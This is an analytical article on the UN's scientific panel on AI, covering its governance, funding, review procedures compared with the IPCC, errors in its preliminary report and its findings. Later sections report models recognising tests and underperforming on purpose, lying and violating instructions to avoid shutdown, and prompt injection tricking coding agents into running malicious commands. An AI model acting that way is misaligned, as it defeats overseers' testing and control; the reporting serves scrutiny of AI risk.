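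The co-chairs sometimes make clear that they are speaking for themselves and not for the Panel. Ressa began one appeal to citizens with "speaking not as a panel chair", and in June Bengio introduced his view of the world's main blind spot as his own opinion. This distinction is easily lost, as with the letter the co-chairs wrote to accompany the report. The UN's press release calls the letter a "personal message" and places it on the same web page as the report. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the Panel, calls it their "introductory letter" in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published by Tech Policy Press.

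Salvaggio goes further, arguing that the report's definition of AI reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He thinks this focus on what systems can do draws attention away from who builds them to do it. That is a fair criticism of Bengio's sentence in the press release but a weaker one of the report. The report's main definition, of systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs, closely follows one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2023, and Bengio was one of the report's 40 authors.

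In their July article, Tucker and colleagues make a more careful version of the charge. They observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the Panel has not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership. The Panel will find this hard to answer without a published method. The co-chairs could more easily reduce the confusion over their own statements by quoting the report in the next press release and sharing the podium with vice-chairs, whom the resolution already allows.

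### One chair for two assessments

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned. In June, Britain asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating that report. Ressa returned to the question in the last minute of the meeting. She mentioned Bengio's role and said the Panel had "relied upon" the report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks, but did not explain how the two would avoid covering the same ground.

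The overlap has practical advantages. The Panel was short of time and could start from a recent review of much of the same research. Bengio knew what that review covered and where its coverage was weak, which may have saved the members weeks.

The drawback is that the two assessments are a weaker check on each other than they seem. A minister who reads the same warning in both may take it as independent confirmation, when the Panel may have got it from the Safety Report. If the Safety Report misjudged some evidence, a chair who had already accepted the mistake could let it pass into the UN report. The Panel's other 39 members are a real safeguard, and the two reports interpret the evidence on jobs differently, so the Panel has not simply copied the Safety Report. But neither the UN nor Bengio has set out a rule for handling conflicts between the two assessments.

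Bengio has a third role at LawZero. At the July launch he said that developers could choose to build AI "heavily focused on honest answers and factuality", even if it was not the most profitable kind. LawZero works on roughly that kind of AI. He may well be right, but this was a researcher's view of where the field should go, and he gave it at a briefing on the Panel's findings.

### The secretariat

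Unpaid members with other jobs cannot produce a report without staff. The United Nations lists 21 people in the Panel's secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates it, and eight people from his office handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three staff members of the United Nations University, the UN's research institution, help with editing and drafting. Nine rapporteurs come from elsewhere in the UN:

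- three from UNESCO
- two from the International Telecommunication Union
- two from the UN human rights office
- one from the UN's industrial development organisation
- one from the Department of Peace Operations

Governments had wanted a narrower role for the UN, limited to administration and logistics, writes Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They did not want UN bodies to advise on the Panel's procedures or the content of its reports, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. According to Oweke, agencies lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates and interpret rules to suit themselves. An agency that helped write the Panel's report could use it to argue that more of its own work is needed.

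For the same reason, Oweke says, governments did not want Gill's office to run the secretariat. They preferred to draw on the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, and the final resolution mentions that group, although the June 2025 draft did not. But the resolution left the arrangements to the Secretary-General, and Gill's office now runs the secretariat, with ITU and UNESCO taking part. The same three bodies had screened the candidates for the Panel.

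The United Nations calls the secretariat's role "enabling" and says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work or review the findings. But the role also includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which goes beyond logistics. Drafting is the clearest example, because whoever turns the notes of 40 experts into paragraphs chooses the wording and the order.

The UN dealt with this by splitting the drafters' reporting lines. The three drafters answer to the Panel on content and language, and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. They must also keep to the secretariat's timelines and share their work with it. The arrangement protects the Panel's control over the wording, but it also lets staff in an office with its own policy agenda see the text while the experts are still working on it.

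The UN describes no such arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, whose agencies have their own AI programmes. UNESCO, for example, wants governments to use its recommendation on the ethics of AI. There is little sign that UNESCO staff steered the report towards that recommendation. Tucker and colleagues in fact criticise the Panel for dwelling on the weaknesses of untested governance frameworks and not building on existing instruments, including UNESCO's. They propose a clear firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

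Public comments by the secretariat are harder to keep separate from the Panel's work. In the press release for the preliminary report, Gill, the official who coordinates the secretariat, said that the realities the report described were now "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The words "independently verified" overstated what the experts had done, because the Panel runs no experiments.

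### Who pays for the Panel

The General Assembly created the Panel without giving it a budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the experts "within existing resources", and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to add voluntary contributions. Those resources were short, and Guterres began the July launch by describing how a rule had required the UN to return money it had never received because governments had not paid their dues. Governments had changed the rule only the day before.

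The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks them for financial and in-kind help and says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without it. Tucker and colleagues point out that the list does not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from in-kind help. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether Spain's contribution paid for the members' meeting in Madrid. The final resolution provides for contributions to be "made public" but does not specify how much detail donors or the UN must give. Negotiators added the disclosure requirement after the June 2025 draft.

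Dependence on gifts makes planning difficult, since a donor can stop giving after any report. It also puts the co-chairs in the awkward position of asking for money from governments that may not like their findings. In June, Bengio told the Assembly that further meetings in person would be vital and asked governments to keep funding them. Neither the United States nor China is a donor, so the two countries that lead in AI cannot put pressure on the Panel by threatening to withdraw funding. But no developing country is a donor either, and a body meant to speak for every region currently relies on three rich governments and one private fund.

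The private fund raises a separate question about conflicts of interest. Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. Anthropic makes Mythos, an AI model that has its own box in the preliminary report, according to Ressa. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not show that a donor changed the Panel's text. Money from technology fortunes is also hard to avoid in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Salvaggio and by Tucker and colleagues, discloses that it too has received grants from Omidyar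 Network.

Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government funds a particular piece of work. That would weaken the link between a donor and a finding, but the Panel would still depend on voluntary donations. Regular UN funding would be more secure, but the Assembly would have to find money in a strained budget for a body whose members the United States voted against appointing.

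## How the reports are written and checked, compared with the IPCC

Governments take part in every stage of an IPCC report except the writing. They agree on its outline, nominate authors, comment on a draft and negotiate the wording of the summary. Governments appointed the Panel's 40 members but had no formal part in its report after that. The Panel could therefore publish within months instead of years, but its report was also checked far less.

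### From outline to approved summary at the IPCC

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate these experts. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the member governments then decide whether to commission the report, and agree on its scope, timetable and budget. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, some governments use this stage to limit how the next report will treat climate change.

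The officers of each working group choose the authors, mostly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. They must aim for a range of scientific views, and a team should normally include at least two people from developing countries. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the 2013 volume on the physical science of climate change, which was one of three volumes. That volume had about five times as many lead authors as the Panel has members.

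The first draft of an IPCC report goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment and never less than six. The authors revise it and send a second draft to experts and governments, who have at least eight weeks to comment. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the chapter they oversee. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

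The full report is too long and technical for governments to negotiate, so they "accept" it, meaning that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. The summary for policymakers requires line-by-line approval, in which governments agree on every sentence.

Governments first send written comments on the final draft of the summary, then meet the authors in a session led by the working group's co-chairs. Delegates propose changes, and the authors explain the science and judge whether each change fits the full report. For a synthesis report, which combines the findings of several volumes, the IPCC sets aside five to seven working days to get through a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages.

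The sessions can also be bad-tempered. In 1990, when governments met to approve an overview of the first assessment, the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted to highlight possible benefits to agriculture, and Brazil brought a new study to dispute the passage on tropical deforestation. The meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

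The authors' role as judges only partly protects the science. *The Politics of Approval* reports that sentences still sometimes become vaguer or disappear. This is unsurprising, because omitting a finding never contradicts it and stating it vaguely rarely does.

### How the IPCC expresses certainty

IPCC authors also follow shared rules for describing how sure they are. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one for confidence in a finding and one for the probability of an outcome.

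To set a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five levels, from very low to very high. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, a page on changingclimate.ca from a Canadian climate assessment that uses the same system, says the scale has "fuzzy boundaries", so two teams could give the same evidence different levels.

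The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probabilities. The version on GreenFacts, a website that reproduces the IPCC's text, includes three optional terms, marked with an asterisk in the table.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
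| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges are nested. An outcome with a 92% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so an author who writes only "likely" tells readers that the evidence does not support the narrower range.

The Panel has no such scale, and its wording varies as a result. Progress in AI is "in some areas accelerating" in the summary of the United Nations report, "potentially accelerating" in the chapter on AI science, and accelerating without qualification in the introduction. The warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is even harder to interpret, because "may" could mean a probability of 1% or 60%.

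A confidence scale would also have helped with the conflicting American and Danish evidence on jobs. An IPCC author might have labelled it "limited evidence, low agreement". The Panel instead draws its conclusion about institutions, and only near the end of the report lists labour-market effects among the subjects on which research is inconclusive. Someone who read only the earlier passage would get too firm an impression.

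Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to adopt calibrated language. Percentages would often be hard to justify for AI, because there are no past cases for estimating the chance of, for example, losing control of an advanced system. But the confidence scale doesn't require percentages, and it is most useful where evidence is limited.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The Panel released its report 120 days after its first meeting. By then it had met once in person and more than 60 times online. The findings fill seven chapters, which probably correspond to the Panel's seven working groups.

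The Panel defines the "broad consensus" behind the text only loosely. Its members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"), and they have not published how many of them must agree to include a sentence. If, as Bengio has said, nobody can veto the majority view, 21 members could in principle outvote 19. The Panel has given no sign that a vote was that close, but readers cannot check.

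The Panel describes its task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its report covers disagreement among outside researchers. On economic growth, for example, it contrasts a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which full automation raises output tenfold. But it does not record where the Panel's 40 members disagreed with each other. In its rules, the IPCC asks authors to identify competing views with significant scientific support and give the arguments for each. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel has played down its internal differences, when showing them is much of the value of such a body.

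Fudan University's commentary *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is more favourable. It praises the members for reaching a high degree of consensus in a very short time and for openly listing gaps in the evidence. The list of gaps deserves the praise, but the quick agreement is harder to assess, because 40 busy people may agree on a sentence because they have tested it thoroughly or because the deadline is near.

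The Panel describes no review by outside experts in its account of how it wrote the report. It presents the preliminary report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which would therefore come after publication. The UN staff who helped draft the report belonged to the secretariat and were not independent reviewers. Governments did not approve any of the report.

The resolution and UN regulations set rules for the Panel's members, but the Panel has published no equivalent to most of the IPCC's written procedures for producing reports. It has not said how it selects evidence, who reviews drafts, how it treats minority views or how it corrects mistakes. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke says that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write such rules and then administer them. The preliminary report names no vice-chairs, so the two co-chairs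 may have to do this work alone.

IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature and must justify including unpublished material. The Panel has no rule on evidence. It warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, but Tucker and colleagues object that its own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This objection applies less to the study of task lengths, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, than to the account of what Anthropic's Mythos model can do in cybersecurity, where the Panel cites the company's own announcement. Much of this information exists nowhere else, and excluding it would leave the report out of date, but the Panel could still tell readers which figures came from the company selling the product.

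In the Panel's defence, the IPCC also began without settled rules. According to *The Politics of Approval*, governments formalised the principle of consensus only after the first assessment, and line-by-line approval later. At one early session, delegates contested every line and sometimes every word of a co-chair's 40-page summary, which became a separate technical summary. The Panel can learn from this experience without repeating it, and its first report is labelled preliminary. A lack of settled rules will be harder to excuse in the annual report due in 2027.

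### The biodiversity panel as a third case

The biodiversity panel IPBES falls between the two in speed, with an assessment cycle of three years, according to Oweke. Governments established it in 2012, and more than 130 have joined, according to IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report*.

IPBES's member governments approve its summaries, as governments do at the IPCC. They approved two at their eleventh plenary session, including one on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Final Versions of IPBES Nexus and Transformative Change Summaries for Policymakers*. When delegates cannot agree, the plenary can send the text to a smaller contact group, which revises it and brings it back, according to the IPBES guide to producing assessments.

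IPBES also has a written fast-track procedure. Gudde and Krug (2023), in *Technical Guideline Series*, list five milestones for a standard assessment: three successive drafts, the version that goes to the plenary and the version that governments approve. A fast-track assessment skips the third draft but still requires approval by governments.

| Step | IPCC | IPBES | The Panel's first report |
|---|---|---|---|
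| Setting the questions | Governments agree on the outline | Governments help to define the questions | Members choose, within the UN mandate |
| Drafts | Two for review, then a final draft | Three, or two on the fast track | Number not published |
| Outside expert review | At least six weeks, then a second round | Part of the assessment process | None described |
| Government review | At least eight weeks | Yes | None |
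| Agreeing the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments, in plenary | Members, by broad consensus |
| Correcting errors | Written protocol | Written procedure | None published |
| Usual cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |

### What a slow cycle would cost

The main argument against the older panels' procedures is that AI advances quickly. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months. The table applies this formula to each panel's cycle, using doubling times of four and seven months from the study the Panel cites.

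| Period | Growth if tasks double every seven months | Growth if tasks double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Four months (the Panel's first report) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| One year (the Panel's annual cycle) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Three years (IPBES) | 35 times | 512 times |
| Six years (IPCC) | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

If AI agents could do tasks that take a person one hour when a six-year, IPCC-style assessment began, then at the slower rate they could do tasks of about 1,250 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work, by the time it was published. At the faster rate, they could do tasks that would take a person about 130 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, because trends of this kind rarely continue unchanged for so long. But the assessment would be badly out of date even if the trend slowed a great deal.

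Progress has also outrun the Panel's own report, even though it was produced much faster. A chart in the report shows that the doubling time has fallen from 6.6 to 4.6 months since October 2024, which means growth of about six times a year instead of 3.5. The Panel gives the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, as 88%. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reported that models had reached 94% by September, so the share of problems that the best model failed had halved within months of the Panel's report.

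Other findings in the report are likely to hold for years, such as those on the concentration of chip manufacturing and on how AI serves only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages well. The Panel could review chapters on these subjects at length and update the ones on capabilities more often. It has promised to revise the report progressively during the year, but has not said which parts it will revise or how.

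The deadline left little time for review. The IPCC requires two review periods that together last at least 14 weeks. The Panel had 17 weeks between its first meeting and publication, so meeting this minimum would have left three weeks for all the writing and revision.

### Errors that a review could have caught

The preliminary report contains mistakes that a reader can find without expertise in AI. The clearest are in the executive summary, which differs in several places from the chapters it summarises.

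| Subject | Executive summary | Body of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Automated laboratories | "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery" | "more than tenfold higher data throughput" |
| New kinds of jobs | "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new" | "roughly 60%" of employment in the United States in 2018, compared with 1940 |
| Tools for governing AI | "concentrated among a few corporations" | "concentrated at the corporate level" |

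The most serious difference concerns laboratories. The summary turns a measured gain in data throughput, the amount of data a laboratory collects in a given time, into a much larger claim about the whole process of discovery. Ten times as much data leads to discoveries ten times faster only if a shortage of data was holding researchers back and the additional data are as useful as the first. Researchers must still analyse the results, make the promising materials and confirm that they work.

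On jobs, the summary gives the wrong starting year and changes "roughly" to "over". More importantly, it doesn't say that the figure is for the United States, so a minister in Kenya or Peru could take it for a global one. The Panel warns that evidence from rich countries may not apply elsewhere. The omission matters more because the summary uses the figure to support the point that technology can create new kinds of work.

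The third difference looks like an editing slip. The governance chapter says that most of the instruments exist at the company level rather than as national or international rules, but the summary says that a few companies hold most of them.

The chapters themselves have problems. In one passage, the United Nations report says that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography. In another, it says that "some 99% of deepfake videos" target women and girls, without limiting the figure to pornography, although its discussion of elections describes 82 deepfakes of public figures. The governance chapter refers readers to section 2.2 for the weaknesses of AI evaluation, but they are in section 2.1.

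The references are also unreliable in places. The Panel supports a statement about gains from AI tools in schools by citing a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that did not involve AI. Two entries on healthcare in African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry must be wrong. A work on machine translation in medicine appears three times under different numbers. The duplicates don't affect the argument, but they suggest that nobody checked the final list as a whole.

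None of this overturns the main conclusions of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The evidence that capabilities are rising quickly, for example, does not depend on the laboratory figure. But even a few mistakes in the summary matter, because it is the part ministers and journalists are most likely to read. The UN published the summary in six languages, but the Panel's website offers the full report only in English and French, so someone reading in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish cannot compare the summary with the chapters in the same language.

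To guard against this kind of error, the IPCC has governments confirm, when they approve a summary, that it is consistent with the facts in the full report. Its rules require consultation with the lead authors to ensure this. The IPCC can still make mistakes. After criticism of its fourth assessment, it asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine its procedures, and it changed several of them after the council reported in 2010. It now also has a protocol for investigating possible errors, which the Panel could easily copy.

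### Whether the Panel should copy the IPCC

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for giving governments a say in the reports. It appeared while governments were still negotiating the Panel's design, and suggested that a council of 40 member states review each annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without ties to industry or government would write the text, which would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A government that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote.

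Their main argument was that governments would be more likely to publicise and use a report they had helped to approve. The two-thirds rule would also avoid the worst delays of the IPCC, where approval needs consensus and a single country can hold up a sentence. On a council of 40, it would take 14 governments to block an amendment or the whole report. Morse and colleagues believed that this would allow a one-year cycle, because each working group would report every six months and the experts could start on the annual report early.

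The proposal would solve the problem of delay but create another by making scientific findings depend on which countries have the votes. At the IPCC, authors can object that a change does not fit the underlying science. Under the two-thirds rule, 27 governments could overrule the experts. The bloc of developing countries makes up about 69% of the UN's membership, so if the council's seats followed the same proportions, the bloc would have 27 or 28 of them and could rewrite a finding alone. However, it would not always vote together, and Morse and colleagues wanted to make sure that the leading AI countries had seats.

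Governments did not create such a council. Critics of the report have not asked for one either, and Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem. Oweke reports that the IPCC's approvals have become harder as climate change has grown more political. Approving a report on AI would probably be just as hard, because the United States and China are home to nearly all the leading AI companies and would have strong reasons to weaken passages about those companies.

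Governments that have no part in approving a report may, however, ignore its findings, as Oweke warns. Approval also gives poorer countries a chance to challenge how scientists from richer ones have framed a problem. *The Politics of Approval* found that 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the IPCC's two most recent assessments came from the United States, Germany and Britain, and that developing countries used the approval sessions to contest the drafts. They have no comparable opportunity at the Panel, although more than half of its members work mainly in Western countries.

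Checking could be improved without giving governments control of the text. The AI Policy Lab (2025), where Tucker and several colleagues work, proposed in its submission to the UN that a scientific advisory board provide oversight and peer review, with a small secretariat to keep the process quick. The proposal separates two jobs that the IPCC combines, checking the science and securing political support. A reviewer from outside the Panel could have spotted the laboratory claim, the missing country and the faulty references without any government taking part.

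Outside review would take time and money, and the Panel's members are unpaid. It would also bring conflicts of interest, since many of the people best qualified to check a chapter on frontier models work for the companies that build them. The IPCC deals with a similar difficulty by inviting a wide range of reviewers and publishing their comments. A six-week expert review, with the comments and replies published afterwards, would fit into the Panel's gap of about ten months between its first report and the next. The members could introduce it without asking governments to change the resolution.

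## What the Panel's preliminary report found

The main finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that AI is gaining capabilities faster than people can measure them or manage their risks. The Panel's central warning, on the report's web page, is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace". The preliminary report, published by the United Nations, includes many figures on the rise in capabilities but far fewer on safeguards, because hardly anyone has tested how well safeguards work.

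### Capability gains and where they stand now

The Panel begins with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, GPQA Diamond covers PhD-level science, and FrontierMath covers mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one scale. The table compares the Panel's figures with higher or more recent ones.

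| Measure | In the Panel's report | Higher or later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | From 8% to 45% in 16 months | 64.7%, using tools, in April 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | From 36% in 2023 to about 95% | Little room left to rise |
| FrontierMath | From 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 | Top score of 174 in November 2026 |
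| Length of software tasks | Doubling every four to seven months | Still growing exponentially in November 2026 |

The score of 45% was probably out of date when the Panel published it. AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost three months earlier. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because Claude Mythos Preview used tools in that test and the Panel does not say whether the models on its leaderboard could.

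Corrections to the benchmark could explain some of the rise on FrontierMath. An audit by Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and scores rose as a result, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If the Panel compared an old score on the faulty version with a new one on the corrected version, the corrections could account for at most about 42 of the 69 percentage points gained.

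According to Epoch AI, the best model of June 2024 scored 130 on the Epoch index. In the November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, the group gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a gain of 44 points in under two and a half years.

The figures on task length come from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The curve has roughly this form:

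*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the expert needs. The agent's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take the expert an hour or less. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can reliably do four-hour tasks.

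The evidence is thinnest for long tasks. In March, METR (2026) described a set of about 230 tasks, each of which a model typically attempts eight times. When METR (2026) reviewed the set in January, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the group had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, which is the slow end of the Panel's range, and said the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

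By June METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially at some work, but they were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

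Other tests had similar results. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

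The Panel had already limited the trend to "certain software tasks" and listed complex projects among AI's remaining weaknesses. But a minister who looks only at its benchmark chart could still conclude that a model that scores 95% in science can do 95% of a scientist's job.

### Concentration in two countries

Most of the computing power used for AI is in the United States. The computing figures in the United Nations report come from research by Pilz and colleagues, and its count of models comes from Stanford University's AI Index.

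| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China produced a third of the notable models with 15% of the known computing power. Chinese developers may get more out of each chip, or they may have secret clusters that the researchers missed. The count of models also doesn't measure how capable each model is.

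Private companies produced 91% of the notable models. The Panel infers that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". At several steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. These companies include ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which makes those chips; and Nvidia, which designs AI chips.

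The Panel puts the annual revenue of leading AI companies at more than $70 billion in 2026, up from about $2 billion in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, account for nearly all of that revenue, partly because the Panel's chart covers five specialised companies and leaves out Google and Meta.

The Panel expects this concentration to cause several harms. Dominant firms could charge high prices, and countries that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of AI. These are standard economic arguments. The Panel also warns of authoritarianism, but on weaker evidence. It cites *Technofascism*, by Panel member Mark Coeckelbergh, and *Technofeudalism*, by the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. Both are political arguments, which can explain how authoritarianism might arise but not how likely it is.

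### Company-run tests and models that recognise them

Frontier developers design most of the tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that without the kind of independent testing that aircraft and medicines go through, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Outside testers still need the developer's cooperation. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2, METR used the model through a programming interface and received some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this at the top of the page, so readers can take it into account, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept the same terms from a drug company.

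A fully independent tester would face other obstacles. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Many tests have also become so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

The hardest problem is that models may detect when they are being tested. The Panel cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) often do. Such a model could behave well until the test ends, or do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous skill. In either case, the tester would learn little about how the model behaves outside tests.

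The Panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other AI agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities, and says that researchers increasingly see this in practice. It mentions models that lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. In that passage, the Panel cites only a research review from May 2024, which cannot show whether deception has become more common in models released since.

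One remedy is to look inside the model. Researchers can read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, although that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They can also train a second program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activity. Outsiders could do this with closed models only if the developer gave them much deeper access than usual.

The Panel's report has a whole section on the limits of benchmarks, so Eryk Salvaggio is unfair when he complains, in an essay for Tech Policy Press, that the Panel relies on benchmarks without acknowledging their limits. But the section comes after the benchmark scores, and the Panel does not apply its warnings to them. For example, it warns that some tests are too easy but does not tell readers that GPQA Diamond is close to becoming one of them.

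### Agents and loss of control

An AI agent can do kinds of damage that a simple chatbot cannot, because it runs code and operates other software. The United Nations report mixes laboratory results with real-world events when it describes these dangers, so the table separates the two.

| Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Models violate safety instructions to avoid a shutdown | Laboratory |
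| Agents beat human researchers at AI engineering tasks of up to two hours, but succeed less often at eight hours | Laboratory |
| Hidden instructions trick coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts | Laboratory, on widely used products |
| A model finds a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Real software, in a developer's own tests |
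| Firefox's developers fix 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of AI, against 20 to 30 a month in 2025 | Observed |
| Criminals use AI to assist in cyberattacks | Observed |
| AI generates 75% of developers' new code | Observed, as a company reports it |

Two of these findings sound broader in the report than their sources support. The Panel writes that "attackers" tricked the coding agents, but its source is a research paper, so the attackers were presumably the researchers. It attributes the 75% figure to "AI developers" in general but cites only a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the figure probably describes one company.

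The cybersecurity findings are the most reliable because other people can confirm a flaw in real software and repair it. The Panel hesitates to call the ability to find such flaws good or bad because a model that finds an old flaw helps whoever learns of it first. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model for that reason.

The evidence on loss of control comes almost entirely from the laboratory. The Panel describes no case in which people lost control of an AI system in ordinary use. It says that the risk "grows significantly" as agents gain independence, but gives no reference. It also says that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped, but the paper it cites, *Corrigibility*, dates from 2015 and could not have assessed the methods of 2026.

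The Panel may well be right on both points. Laboratory tests can reveal a flaw before it hurts anyone, as crash tests do for cars. If somebody had found a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, critics would surely have pointed to it. But the Panel does not estimate how often the behaviours that researchers provoke in experiments occur in normal use, where they may be common or very rare.

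### Languages, capacity and jobs

Most countries import AI, and it often works badly in their languages. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations that AI developers need to include them. Recent studies suggest that the gap between AI's performance in dominant languages and in others is not narrowing.

The consequences can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, when a patient was being told what was in the drip, "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text. Their safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as a scam on an East African mobile payment system.

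The Panel argues that countries need both access to AI and people who can test and adapt foreign models. Most governments lack such people, including many in rich countries. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) offer a partial solution. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patients' data there, and the developer cannot later withdraw access. But anyone can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards.

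The Panel uses an outdated figure when it reports that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", citing a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development body. The number matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which left out UN agreements. By the time the Panel wrote its report, all of those countries could take part in UN negotiations on AI, and many had voted to appoint the Panel.

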